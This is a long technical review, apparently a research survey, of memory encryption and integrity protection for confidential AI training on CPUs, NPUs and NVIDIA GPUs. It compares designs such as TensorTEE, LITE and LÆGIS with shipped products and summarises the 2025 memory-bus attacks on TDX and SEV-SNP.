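Suppose eight neighbouring lines have the version numbers 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 7, and the tracker detects that the processor streams them together. The hardware adds one to the highest number and stores the result, 8, in the parent node as the version number for all 512 bytes. None of the lines has used 8 before, so re-encrypting them with it does not reuse a pad. The hardware removes the eight old numbers from the tree, and later checks start one level higher, or three levels higher for a 32 KB block.

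To split the block again, the hardware gives each line its own copy of the version number, 8. The data can stay as it is, because each line's address and version number are unchanged.

The hardware merges MACs by hashing them in sequence:

MAC(block) = hash(… hash(hash(MAC 1), MAC 2) …, MAC n)

This catches the swapped lines and cancelling changes that an XOR can miss, but the processor has to combine the lines in a fixed order. The hardware also packs merged MACs together, so one 64-byte line holds eight MACs instead of one and seven gaps.

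#### The cost of a wrong guess

The design predicts the next access from the previous ones, and 26.5% of requests needed a different block size from the one recorded. To save work, the hardware waits until the next access to the data before changing its block size, because that access often fetches the necessary data anyway. Lee and colleagues break the requests down as follows:

| Situation | Share of requests | Extra data to fetch |
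|---|---|---|
| Right size | 73.5% | none |
| Block should be larger, next access is a write | 8.1% | none |
| Block should be larger, read after a read | 8.8% | tree nodes up to the root |
| Block should be larger, read after a write | 5.2% | the same nodes, usually already cached |
| Block should be smaller, read-only data | 1.6% | the separate MACs |
| Block should be smaller, other data | 2.8% | the whole block |

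The mistake that adds the most overhead affects only 2.8% of requests, but it can make the hardware fetch 32 KB to use 64 bytes. The breakdown includes only fetches, although the hardware must also write re-encrypted data back to memory when it enlarges a block, even if the program was only reading. In a smaller set of tests, removing all switching overhead improved performance by a further 4.4%.

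#### Shorter paths through the tree

Lee and colleagues also combined their design with two earlier methods that split the tree into subtrees. Bonsai Merkle Forests keeps the roots of frequently used subtrees on the chip, so a check can stop there instead of continuing to the main root. PENGLAI removes the parts of the tree that cover unused memory. Both methods let a check skip levels near the top of the tree, while larger blocks remove levels near the bottom.

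Across 250 combinations of one CPU program, one GPU program and two NPU programs, fixed 64-byte protection increased the average run time by 33.9%. Using four block sizes reduced the overhead to 19.6%, and adding subtrees reduced it to 12.7%. Compared with 64-byte protection, run time fell by about 11% and 16%. The paper reports these reductions as 14.2% and 21.1%, but those figures are percentage points of the unprotected run time.

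In a more detailed test of 11 combinations, performance improved by 24.2% on the CPU and 22.7% on the GPU, but only 9.5% on the NPUs. The NPUs send requests in large bursts that delay the other processors, so handling these bursts faster helps the CPU and GPU most. Allowing only two block sizes instead of four slowed the programs by 3.3%.

The simulated chip resembles NVIDIA's Orin, which is for robots and vehicles, and none of the NPU workloads involved training. A data-centre accelerator would probably need a larger tracker. With 17 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a 1 GHz clock, the simulated chip can transfer about eight 32 KB chunks in 16,000 cycles, so 12 tracker entries are enough for steady streams. An accelerator with 2 TB/s of bandwidth and a 1.5 GHz clock could transfer more than 600 in the same number of cycles. Tracking all of them would take less than 50 KB of on-chip storage, which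 is feasible, but the simulations don't show whether the predictions would be as accurate with so many streams at once.

### What transparency costs

Existing programs can run unchanged on all these designs. The hardware increments the version numbers, so a compiler error cannot make the processor reuse a pad, as it could with MGX. A wrong guess about a block's size slows the program but leaves the data protected.

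Hardware that does not know the access pattern has higher overhead in most cases. MGX lengthened simulated training by 4.7%, whereas Yuan's adaptive design lost 10.2% of throughput and Lee and colleagues' design added 12.7% to run time even with subtrees. The comparison is rough, because the chips differ and the GPU tests used programs chosen to be memory-intensive. The transparent designs also save little storage, because they must reserve space for fine-grained metadata everywhere in case a large block has to be split again.

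Training is more predictable than the mixed programs in these tests because it repeats nearly the same operations on the same tensors at every step. A detector should therefore be able to use the patterns from one step to predict the next accurately. TensorTEE relies on this repetition to detect tensors in the CPU. Training frameworks that already track where each tensor begins and ends could pass that information to the hardware as a hint, which would probably remove many of the remaining wrong guesses. If the hardware still assigned the version numbers itself, a bad hint would only slow the program down.

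## What happens when the CPU and the accelerator protect blocks of different sizes?

When an accelerator's memory is too small for the optimizer state, the CPU can store it, and the two chips exchange gradients and weights at every training step. If the CPU keeps a version number for every 64-byte line and the accelerator keeps one for every tensor, neither chip can decrypt the other's data, so they have to convert it at each exchange. Han and colleagues designed TensorTEE largely to avoid this conversion. In their simulation of a conventional system training GPT2-M, a language model with 345 million parameters, the transfers took more than twice as long as the forward and backward passes.

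### What the two chips exchange

Han and colleagues use the training method from *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) as their test case. It runs Adam on the CPU and keeps a single copy of the optimizer state in CPU memory, regardless of the number of GPUs. The method lets one GPU train a model ten times larger than before.

In Han and colleagues' version, the gradients are 32-bit numbers and the returning weights are 16-bit. For GPT2-M, each step transfers 1.38 GB of gradients and 0.69 GB of weights. The simulated PCIe 4.0 link can carry about 32 GB/s in each direction, so these transfers take at least 43 ms and 22 ms, respectively. Without protection, the gradient transfer adds little to the step time because the accelerator can send the last layer's gradients while computing those of earlier layers. The weight transfer is harder to overlap with computation because the next forward pass needs the new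 weights.

### Why neither chip can read the other's ciphertext

In counter mode, the encryption pad depends on the key, the address and the version number. Suppose the accelerator writes a 32 MiB gradient at version 203, and the system copies the ciphertext unchanged into CPU memory. To decrypt the first line, the CPU uses its own key, the new address and the version number in its own metadata for that location, perhaps 57. None of these matches what the accelerator used, so the line decrypts to meaningless data. The MAC check also fails, because the CPU needs a separate MAC for each of the gradient's 524,288 lines, while the accelerator may have only one for the whole tensor. Han and colleagues point out that sharing a key would not be enough, because each chip's encryption engine is fixed in hardware and uses its own metadata format.

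Conventional designs therefore convert the data to a common format for the journey. Sending weights from the CPU to the accelerator takes five steps:

1. The CPU reads the weights from its protected memory and decrypts them.
2. It encrypts them with a key that both chips hold, and writes them to a bounce buffer, a region of unprotected memory that the device can access.
3. The encrypted weights cross the PCIe link into unprotected accelerator memory.
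4. The accelerator reads and decrypts them.
5. It encrypts them again under its own scheme and writes them to its protected memory.

Gradients go through the same steps in the opposite direction.

*LITE* (Yudha, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) had already described this problem for GPUs, calling it "encryption domain crossing". The paper reports that crossing increased execution time by 60%, and by 322% in the worst case, whereas protecting the GPU's memory added 16%. The comparison is rough because the paper measured the crossing on a real machine but took the 16% from a simulation.

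### Why conversion holds up the computation

Without conversion, the sender reads each byte from its memory once and the receiver writes it to its memory once. With conversion, the sender reads the data, writes it to the bounce buffer and reads it again to send it. The receiver writes the data, reads it and writes it again. Each side therefore moves three times as much data over its memory bus.

To keep up with a 32 GB/s link, the accelerator would need 96 GB/s of memory bandwidth for conversion, three quarters of the simulated NPU's 128 GB/s. In Han and colleagues' simulation, re-encryption occupied a similar share of the bandwidth, 84%. The backward pass needs that bandwidth too, so the NPU has to finish computing before it sends the gradients.

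A small accelerator may also have too few cipher engines. In the simulation, one AES engine supplied 8 GB/s, while computation alone needed at least 20 GB/s. Adding engines takes up more of the chip, and Han and colleagues cite a study in which one fast engine used nearly 35% of a small NPU's logic gates. In their main tests, they gave every memory channel its own engine, so memory bandwidth was the main constraint.

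Han and colleagues report what share of the step each activity takes for GPT2-M. The last column below converts these shares into times, assuming the NPU's own computation takes equally long in both systems.

| Part of the step | Share, no protection | Share, mismatched protection | Time, if the unprotected step takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU computation | 65% | 22% | 65 |
| Adam on the CPU | 23% | 25% | 74 |
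| Sending weights | 9% | 18% | 53 |
| Sending gradients | 3% | 35% | 103 |
| Whole step | 100% | 100% | 295 |

Protection makes a step take about three times as long and raises communication's share of it from 12% to 53%. With protection, the gradients take twice as long to send as the weights, as expected from their sizes if nothing overlaps. On that basis, the unprotected gradient transfer would have taken about 18 units without overlap. Losing the overlap therefore accounts for about 15 of the 100 extra units, and slower transfers account for the other 85.

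Speeding up the transfers would help more than speeding up Adam. A step would take about 151 units if only the transfers ran at their unprotected speed, and about 244 if only Adam did.

### Adam under line-by-line protection

The simulated CPU has eight cores, two channels of DDR4 memory and a 32 KB metadata cache. Its memory protection resembles Intel's SGX engine. Protection made Adam take 2.64 times as long on four threads and 3.65 times as long on eight. Adding threads helped less and less under protection, because metadata traffic meant that memory, rather than arithmetic, limited Adam's speed.

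The 3.65-fold slowdown is surprisingly high, because metadata in this layout adds only about 27% to the traffic of streamed reads and at most 54% to that of writes. For traffic alone to cause the slowdown, the CPU would have to move more than two lines of metadata for every line of data, and the metadata cache would be almost useless. Han and colleagues do not report the cache's hit rate. They calibrated their simulator against a real SGX processor, so part of the slowdown may come from waiting for tree nodes rather than from limited bandwidth.

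### How TensorTEE finds tensors in the CPU

CPU instructions refer to addresses, not tensors, so TensorTEE's hardware has to work out where each tensor is. It does this with a detector in the memory controller. Patterns are normally hard to find there, because requests arrive only after the caches have changed their order. The requests also use physical addresses, and the operating system may scatter a tensor's pages across physical memory. TensorTEE connects the detector directly to the cores, so that it receives the program's virtual addresses in their original order. The detector works during the cache lookup, which hides most of its delay.

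The detector has a meta table with 512 entries. Each entry records a tensor's address range, shape, version number and MAC. A smaller unit, the tensor filter, collects addresses that the table does not cover. Suppose Adam reads an array of weights for the first time, and every line is at version 50:

1. The table does not cover the first four lines, so the CPU reads their version numbers from memory in the usual way. The four addresses are evenly spaced and have the same version number, so the hardware creates a table entry for them.
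2. The fifth line lies just beyond the end of the entry. The CPU guesses that its version number is also 50 and starts to decrypt, while it fetches the stored number to check the guess. The guess is right, and the entry grows by one line.
3. The entry keeps growing in this way until it covers the array.
4. At the next training step, the weights are at version 51. Every line is now inside the entry, so the CPU takes the number from the table and does not need the stored number or the integrity tree.

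The first pass saves little, because the CPU still reads all the stored numbers. After that, Adam speeds up quickly:

| Run time relative to no protection | 4 threads | 8 threads |
|---|---|---|
| SGX-like protection | 2.64 | 3.65 |
| TensorTEE, 1st iteration | 2.56 | 3.32 |
| TensorTEE, 2nd iteration | 1.56 | 1.54 |
| TensorTEE, 10th iteration | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| TensorTEE, 40th iteration | 1.05 | 1.03 |

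By the fifth iteration, 80% of requests fell inside an existing entry, and by the twentieth, 95% did. Training runs often have tens of thousands of iterations, so the slow start hardly matters. SoftVN, which relies on the program to declare its tensors, had 13% overhead with eight threads in the same simulation.

The detector also handles tiled data. Each row of a tile first gets its own entry, and the hardware then merges entries whose shapes, spacing and version numbers match, even if they are not adjacent in memory. After a single multiplication of 256-by-256 matrices in 64-by-64 tiles, 98.8% of requests fell inside an entry. The NPU can speed up detection further, because its transfer commands already contain the address and size of each tensor.

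#### Confirming that each line changes once

A shared version number is correct only if the CPU has written every line of the tensor equally often. TensorTEE checks this with a bitmap that has one bit per line. For example, a tensor of four lines might start at version 50 with the bits 0000. Each write flips the bit for its line. Once the bits are 1111, the shared number becomes 51. The next update flips them back to 0000, so the hardware never has to clear them.

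If the CPU writes a line whose bit has already flipped, the hardware deletes the table entry and goes back to using the version number stored for each line. It does the same if the update reaches the end of the tensor with some lines still unwritten. The stored numbers are always available because the CPU keeps updating them in the background. A detector error therefore slows the program but does not weaken protection.

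Those background updates still use memory bandwidth. The CPU probably still reads a MAC for every line too, since Han and colleagues allow delayed verification only on the NPU. An overhead of 3% is low for a task that streams so much data, probably because unprotected Adam left some of the simulated memory bandwidth unused. If so, the overhead would be higher on a CPU where Adam already saturates the memory bus.

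The bitmap may be a weak point. At one bit per 64 bytes, 120 GB of optimizer state needs a bitmap of about 234 MB. Only 6 KB of it is cached on the chip, and the rest sits in DRAM, where Han and colleagues rely on hardware isolation to protect it. Isolation keeps other software out, but their threat model also includes an attacker with a probe on the memory bus. That attacker might change a bit to conceal a second write to a line, then replay the first one. To prevent this, the bitmap would need its own integrity and freshness protection.

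### Sending the ciphertext directly

With one version number and one MAC per tensor on both chips, TensorTEE can transfer ciphertext without converting it. The CPU and the NPU first attest to each other. They then agree on a memory encryption key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties establish a shared secret over a public connection. The key stays inside the two chips. To fetch weights from the CPU:

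1. The NPU requests an address range.
2. The CPU's memory controller looks up the tensor in the meta table, and sends its version number, MAC and address through an encrypted channel.
3. At the same time, the ciphertext moves from the CPU's memory to the NPU's memory unchanged.
4. Once both have arrived, the NPU can make the right pads and decrypt the weights when it needs them.

The metadata takes up a few dozen bytes regardless of tensor size. Each byte of data crosses each memory bus once and needs no cipher engine on the way, so the NPU can again send gradients during the backward pass. In the simulation, gradient communication became 18.7 times faster.

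The NPU needs the tensor's original address because the CPU used that address to make the pads. Han and colleagues' encryption formula uses the physical address, but a 32 MiB tensor may occupy 8,192 scattered 4 KiB pages, which a single address range cannot describe. Han and colleagues also mention giving each enclave its own key so that identical virtual addresses do not cause problems, which suggests that the pads depend on virtual addresses instead.

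#### The risk of a shared key

If the CPU and the NPU encrypt with the same key, they could produce the same pad. This could happen if the CPU writes optimizer state at version 51 and the NPU writes an intermediate result to the same numerical address in its own memory, also at version 51. Anyone who recorded both ciphertexts could XOR them to cancel out the pad. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) describes existing GPU systems as using a separate key for each direction of transfer.

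Han and colleagues do not explain how TensorTEE prevents such a collision. A simple solution would be to reserve one bit of the version number to identify the chip, much as MGX reserves two bits to separate features, weights and gradients.

Choosing a key is harder on a server with eight accelerators. If they all share a key with the CPU, an attacker who extracts it from one chip can decrypt the memory of all the others. If each has its own key, the CPU can send its ciphertext directly to only one of them and has to re-encrypt the weights for the rest.

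### Results for twelve models

Han and colleagues simulated training for 12 language models with between 117 million and 6.7 billion parameters. On average, TensorTEE was 4.0 times faster than the mismatched system and 2.1% slower than training without protection. The mismatched system therefore took roughly four times as long as an unprotected one. The advantage was larger for the bigger models:

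| Model | Parameters | Batch size | Speedup over mismatched protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 117 million | 60 | 2.1 |
| GPT2-M | 345 million | 22 | 3.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 10 | 4.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 2.8 billion | 6 | 5.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.7 billion | 2 | 5.5 |

Batch size seems to explain this trend better than the reason Han and colleagues give, which is that big models transfer and update more data. A model with twice as many parameters has twice as many gradients to send, but it also needs about twice as much computation per example, so the ratio of data transfer to computation stays about the same at a fixed batch size. However, larger models leave less room in the NPU's 40 GB of memory, so the batch shrinks from 60 examples to 2 and the NPU computes only briefly between transfers. Training runs that add up gradients over many small batches would run Adam and return weights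 less often, which would reduce TensorTEE's advantage.

The simulated hardware also favours TensorTEE. The NPU computes about as fast as an NVIDIA A100, but a 40 GB A100 has a memory bandwidth of about 1.5 TB/s, twelve times the NPU's. Converting data at the full speed of the link would use 96 GB/s, about 6% of the A100's bandwidth, leaving plenty for the backward pass. The simulated CPU's two memory channels provide 38 GB/s, barely more than the link, whereas server CPUs commonly have eight or more channels. Much of the fourfold slowdown probably comes from this low memory bandwidth, so a data-centre machine with the same mismatch in block sizes would slow down less.

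Faster links could bring the problem back. Han and colleagues mention NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module, as an example of where hardware is heading. Its link can carry about 450 GB/s in each direction, nearly as much as the CPU's memory can deliver. If each transfer had to pass through that memory three times, the link could run at only about a third of its speed.

The fourfold speedup also depends on the baseline, which combines an SGX-like CPU, an MGX-like NPU and a transfer protocol from Graviton, an early research design for GPUs. All three are well known in the research literature, but no vendor sells this combination. The speedup applies to customers who want freshness protection in both memories, and is little evidence of what to expect on machines without it.

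The meta table's 512 entries were enough for the models tested, and the benefit declines gradually when a model needs more. Whether a larger model exceeds the limit depends on how the software arranges its data. Adam uses up to five arrays for each weight matrix, so 512 entries would cover only about 100 matrices if every array had its own entry. According to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), ZeRO-Offload merges all the parameters into one long tensor, which would need far fewer entries. But if a single MAC covered all the weights, the NPU would have to receive the entire model before it could verify any layer.

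### Other evidence and other remedies

*SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 TEE designs for accelerators, also identifies the mismatch as a source of overhead. In its simulation of inference on language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, preparing and synchronising metadata added 48% to 73% to the time before the first token, and converting data added 40% to 45% to the time spent generating later tokens. These overheads are far smaller than the one for offloaded training, which has to move gradients and update every weight at each step.

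Wang and colleagues also looked at newer designs that let a device access a TEE's memory directly. These designs don't need bounce buffers, which removes some of the copying. But if the accelerator encrypts its own memory at a different granularity from the CPU, the chips still have to re-encrypt the data.

Lee and colleagues, who proposed the integrity tree with four block sizes, have a different objection to TensorTEE and similar designs. They argue that on-chip version numbers suit only machine learning, because the chip can track only a limited number of address ranges. This limit matters more on a phone or in a car, where many kinds of program share one memory, than on a server that trains a single model with a few hundred tensors. In Lee and colleagues' own design, the CPU and the NPUs share one memory and one protection engine, so nothing has to be converted. Han and colleagues agree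 that such integrated chips avoid the problem, but consider them too slow to train language models.

LITE, by Yudha and colleagues, encrypts data in software on the GPU with the same cipher and key as the CPU, so ciphertext can move between the chips unchanged. It slowed GPU programs with regular memory accesses by 1.1% and those with irregular accesses by 55.7%. Direct transfer was easier to achieve in LITE than in TensorTEE because LITE assumes an attacker who can read memory but not change it. LITE therefore has no version numbers or MACs to keep consistent, and it would not detect a replay.

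Yang and Jog keep the conversion but try to do it earlier. They studied NVIDIA GPUs that keep data unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory, so only the CPU has to re-encrypt data before sending it. Both chips work out the input for each new encryption pad by counting transfers, so the CPU cannot encrypt a page until it knows which page comes next, and the GPU has to wait. Their design, LÆGIS, instead stores a separate number for each page in the GPU's memory, which lets the CPU encrypt pages in advance and in any order.

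In simulations of programs whose data moves to the GPU on demand, LÆGIS ran 2.22 times as fast as the existing method on average. ZeRO-Offload would probably gain less. It sends the same tensors in the same order at every step, so even with the existing method the CPU could often encrypt each layer's weights in advance, as soon as Adam had finished with that layer.

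## Which guarantees do shipped CPUs and GPUs leave out?

Vendors of confidential-computing hardware avoid most metadata traffic by leaving out the guarantees that require it. Intel's current server CPUs encrypt memory but do not detect replays. NVIDIA's H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted and relies on the chip package to keep probes out.

### From access control to hidden addresses

Memory protection comes in several strengths, which differ in what an attacker with a probe on the memory bus can still do:

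| Protection | Metadata in memory | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access control only | none | read and change everything |
| Encryption without version numbers | none | notice repeated data, scramble data, restore old data |
| Encryption without version numbers, plus MACs | MACs | notice repeated data, restore old data |
| Version numbers, MACs and an integrity tree | about 27% of the data with 64-byte blocks | see which addresses the chip uses |
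| Hidden addresses as well | depends on the design | little, short of opening the package |

With access control only, the hardware refuses requests from software outside the TEE, but the memory holds plaintext. This stops an administrator who logs in remotely from reading the memory, but someone with a probe can still copy the weights at every training step or replace them.

Encryption without version numbers, which *Counter-light Memory Encryption* calls counterless encryption, uses only the key, the address and the data. The usual form is AES-XTS. As in TNPU, writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. AES-XTS encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or eight 16-bit weights. An attacker who records memory before and after an optimizer step can therefore see which groups of eight weights changed, and so which layers the customer has frozen during fine-tuning. If the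 optimizer updates only the embedding rows for tokens in the current batch, the attacker also learns which tokens the batch contained. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights through ciphertext leaks.

An attacker who alters AES-XTS ciphertext can't control what it decrypts to, because any change randomises a whole 16-byte block. If the block held eight weights in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, there is about a 99% chance that at least one would become larger than a million in magnitude or not a valid number, and the training loss would probably jump. Restoring old ciphertext is much harder to notice, because it decrypts to genuine weights from an earlier step. The attacker could use this to keep a layer frozen or make the model train on an old batch again.

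A MAC for every line detects the random data but not the replay, because the attacker can restore the old MAC along with the old data. Detecting the replay requires version numbers that the attacker cannot roll back, which an integrity tree provides. If the encryption also uses these version numbers, writing the same data again no longer produces the same ciphertext.

Hiding the addresses requires different memory hardware. *Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) describes earlier research designs, including InvisiMem, that put trusted logic inside the memory package. The processor and this logic communicate over an encrypted channel, so a probe cannot read the addresses. InvisiMem also needs no freshness checks, because an attacker cannot reach the stored data to replace it. However, it requires replacing all of the computer's ordinary DRAM with this more expensive memory.

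### What current CPUs protect

| CPU protection | Encryption | MAC per line | Detects replays on the memory bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation SGX | with version numbers | 56 bits | yes |
| Scalable SGX | AES-XTS | none | no |
| Intel TDX | AES-XTS | 28 bits | no |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AES-XTS | none | no |

Scalable SGX, Intel's later version of SGX for servers, covers all of physical memory. Dong and colleagues say it provides only partial confidentiality, because its ciphertext can repeat, and no integrity or freshness. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs need a host CPU with TDX or AMD's SEV technology.

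TDX uses Intel's TME-MK encryption engine. According to Wang and colleagues, the engine's 28-bit MAC is stored in memory bits normally used for error correction. The MAC arrives with the data, so it adds no memory traffic, but it leaves fewer bits for correcting errors. A blind forgery succeeds once in about 268 million attempts on average, far more often than with the 56-bit MAC in first-generation SGX. The shorter MAC is easier to justify with AES-XTS than with counter mode, because counter mode lets an attacker flip a chosen bit of a weight.

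A longer MAC would fit in the same place. Server DDR5 memory typically has 16 bytes for error correction per 64 bytes of data. A research design called Synergy uses 8 of those bytes for a MAC, which also detects ordinary memory errors, and the other 8 for parity bits that correct those errors. MACs can therefore add almost no overhead on a CPU, which leaves version numbers and their tree as the main overhead.

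All three current products also restrict which software can access protected memory. A malicious hypervisor cannot simply write old data back into a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, so the missing freshness check matters mainly for physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP over AMD's older versions because it protects against attacks on memory integrity. This isolation can also fail. Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection using only software.

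### Why Intel gave up the integrity tree

First-generation SGX protected 128 MB of memory. Programs that needed more had to swap pages in and out of the protected region. Dong and colleagues cite a study that found fivefold slowdowns for some of these programs. The weights and optimizer state in the earlier ZeRO-Offload example take up 120 GB, about 900 times the protected memory.

A bigger tree would need one more level for every eightfold increase in memory. Dong and colleagues calculate that each read or write can cause up to 7 extra memory accesses when the tree covers 128 MB, and up to 13 when it covers 28 TB. The processor avoids the worst case when its cache supplies the version number, but a 32 KB cache per core does so only 60% to 70% of the time, and less often as the protected memory grows, because the same cache then covers a smaller part of it.

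Storing the version numbers is also a problem, because at 56 bits per line they alone would take about 110 GB on a server with 1 TB of memory. More compact layouts reduce this, and researchers have proposed trees for up to 64 GB of protected memory. Training servers have far more than that, and Intel chose to protect all of it without guaranteeing freshness.

### What encryption without version numbers costs

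Counterless encryption adds delay but no memory traffic. With AES-XTS, the processor cannot prepare a pad in advance, as it can in counter mode, so it starts decrypting only when the data arrives.

Wang and colleagues measured this delay on an Intel Xeon Silver 4314 processor, using a test program that waits for each memory read before it starts the next. Turning encryption on added 10 nanoseconds to each read. They then ran a set of programs with irregular memory accesses, including PageRank and breadth-first search, and found an average slowdown of 9%.

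Training should usually lose less than 9%. Adam goes through long arrays in order, so the processor can request each cache line well before it needs it, and the extra 10 nanoseconds cause no noticeable delay. The 9% figure is more relevant to lookups in large embedding tables, where the processor cannot easily predict the next address.

Wang and colleagues' own design, Counter-light, uses version numbers to remove most of the delay. It stores each line's version number in the error-correction bits, so the number arrives with the data. While the data is on its way, the processor runs the address through AES. It then looks up the AES result for the version number in a small table and combines the two results to make the pad. Many lines share a version number, and earlier research found that such a table had the right entry for at least 90% of cache misses.

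Counter-light encrypts memory lines using version numbers, but it switches to ordinary counterless encryption when the memory bus is busy, since maintaining the numbers takes bandwidth. Irregular programs ran at 98% of their unencrypted speed, and the worst case was 1.4% slower than counterless encryption. Counter-light has no freshness protection because it uses version numbers only to make decryption faster. An attacker can still replace a line and its number with older copies.

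### Does NVIDIA encrypt GPU memory?

*CloakLM* and *Confidential LLM Inference* disagree on this, as described earlier. Wang and Oswald list memory encryption as a feature of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The evidence supports *CloakLM*'s description of Hopper's memory as unencrypted. Gu and colleagues, who tested an H100, explain that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU processes them. In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU but never say that the GPU encrypts its HBM. They do mention keys for encrypting and decrypting "GPU memories", but the phrase is ambiguous because the GPU also uses keys to encrypt data that leaves its memory.

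In the release notes for its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external DRAM. The notes contain no such statement for the H100 or for the B200, the Blackwell GPU for large training servers. The simplest explanation is that NVIDIA encrypts memory that a probe can reach and leaves memory inside the package unencrypted. The notes do not mention a MAC or freshness for the RTX PRO 6000, so it may not detect replays.

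| GPU | Its own memory | Link to the CPU | Links to other GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM, unencrypted | encrypted | unencrypted |
| B200 | HBM, apparently unencrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 | external DRAM, encrypted | encrypted | one GPU per virtual machine in the 2025 release |

#### The firewall around the H100's memory

When an H100 starts in confidential mode, it sets aside most of its memory as a compute protected region. A firewall prevents the host from reading or writing this region over PCIe. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has accessed the region, any attempt by that engine to access memory outside the region causes a fault. Data can leave only through copy engines, which encrypt outgoing data and decrypt and verify incoming data.

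The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a malicious host and reads every four-byte field in the 16 MB register space. In normal mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and only 1,042 fields, or about 0.02%, still returned a value. NVIDIA doesn't document those 1,042 fields, so Gu and colleagues could not tell whether they are harmless and asked the company to explain what each one does.

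The H100 has no encryption or MAC for its HBM, so it relies on attackers being unable to probe inside the package. As long as they can't, the HBM is better protected than its place at the bottom of the scale suggests, because even the addresses stay hidden.

### Links between the chips

The H100 protects its PCIe traffic with AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with a MAC. A number that changes with each message takes the place of a version number. The receiver decrypts using its own count instead of relying on a number from the sender. If an attacker resends an old message, the receiver's count has already advanced, so the MAC check fails.

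Guaranteeing freshness adds much less overhead on a link than in memory. Messages arrive in a fixed order, so one counter in each direction is enough for a whole channel. Memory reads can come in any order, so the chip needs the current version number for each address.

As with version numbers, the GPU must never use the same message number twice with the same key. NVIDIA's software can replace the key before the numbers run out, but NVIDIA says this does not work in Protected PCIe, the mode for using eight Hopper GPUs together. In that mode, the application crashes when the numbers run out. NVIDIA's workaround is to restart the virtual machine, which operators could do between checkpoints in a training run lasting weeks.

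Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands that the CPU's driver sends to the GPU's control processor. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the queue's read and write positions in plaintext. A malicious host can therefore track when commands run, and it might be able to repeat, reorder or skip some of them by changing the positions. The duration of large memory transfers on this channel also reveals their size. The host can tamper with the signals confirming that the GPU has erased freed memory, because they are unprotected.

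Gu and colleagues could not fully check the transfer of batches and weights, the data path that matters most for training. NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software handles this transfer, so they had to use the encryption keys it requests to infer how it protects the data.

#### Gradients on NVLink

In Protected PCIe mode, Hopper GPUs encrypt traffic to the CPU but not to one another. NVIDIA made this choice for performance, according to one of its presentations that Gu and colleagues cite. Gradients therefore cross NVLink and its switches in plaintext during an all-reduce. NVIDIA compensates by assigning all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single virtual machine, so no other customer shares the links. Someone who tapped the links could still read the gradients, or corrupt the model by changing them.

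Blackwell encrypts NVLink, but the August 2025 software release allowed only one B200 per virtual machine, a limit NVIDIA called temporary. A later NVIDIA post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

NVIDIA's 2026 platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends this to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts every bus. Each CPU has 1.5 TB of LPDDR5x memory, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Encrypting the bus to that memory would keep a probe from reading optimizer state stored there, but it would not by itself guarantee that the CPU gets the latest version back.

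GPUs should also eventually be able to access a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, over a PCIe link that the hardware encrypts. This removes the bounce buffer and its software encryption. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained initial support for the new method only in February 2026. The new method protects data on the link, but freshness in the CPU's memory still depends on the CPU.

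### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on CPU memory encryption: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Like DDRop, all three use an interposer, a board between the memory module and its socket. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, works on DDR5, which the newest servers use.

Earlier research put the cost of a memory interposition set-up at about $170,000, but SecurityWeek reports that the off-the-shelf parts for the TEE.fail board cost under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). That requirement would stop a thief with a few minutes in the server room, but not a cloud provider, which already controls the host's kernel.

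SC Media identifies deterministic encryption in Intel's and AMD's chips as the cause. Intel (2025) describes the general method, in which an attacker watches the bus and, when data can take only a few values, compiles a dictionary that matches each ciphertext with its plaintext. The researchers used this kind of leak to extract cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News (2025), these sometimes included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

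AMD's newest processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which keeps host software from reading encrypted memory. It did not stop TEE.fail, because the attack's interposer records the ciphertext directly from the wires.

TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation without attacking the GPU's memory. A confidential GPU relies on the virtual machine that controls it, so a provider with a stolen CPU attestation key can pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one. The customer then sends the dataset's decryption key to a machine where the provider can read everything. For a provider with physical access, this attack is far easier than opening an H100 package, so the CPU's DRAM is currently the weaker part of the system.

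#### The vendors' reply

Intel responded that its threat model still excludes such physical attacks. AMD also published an advisory, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix.

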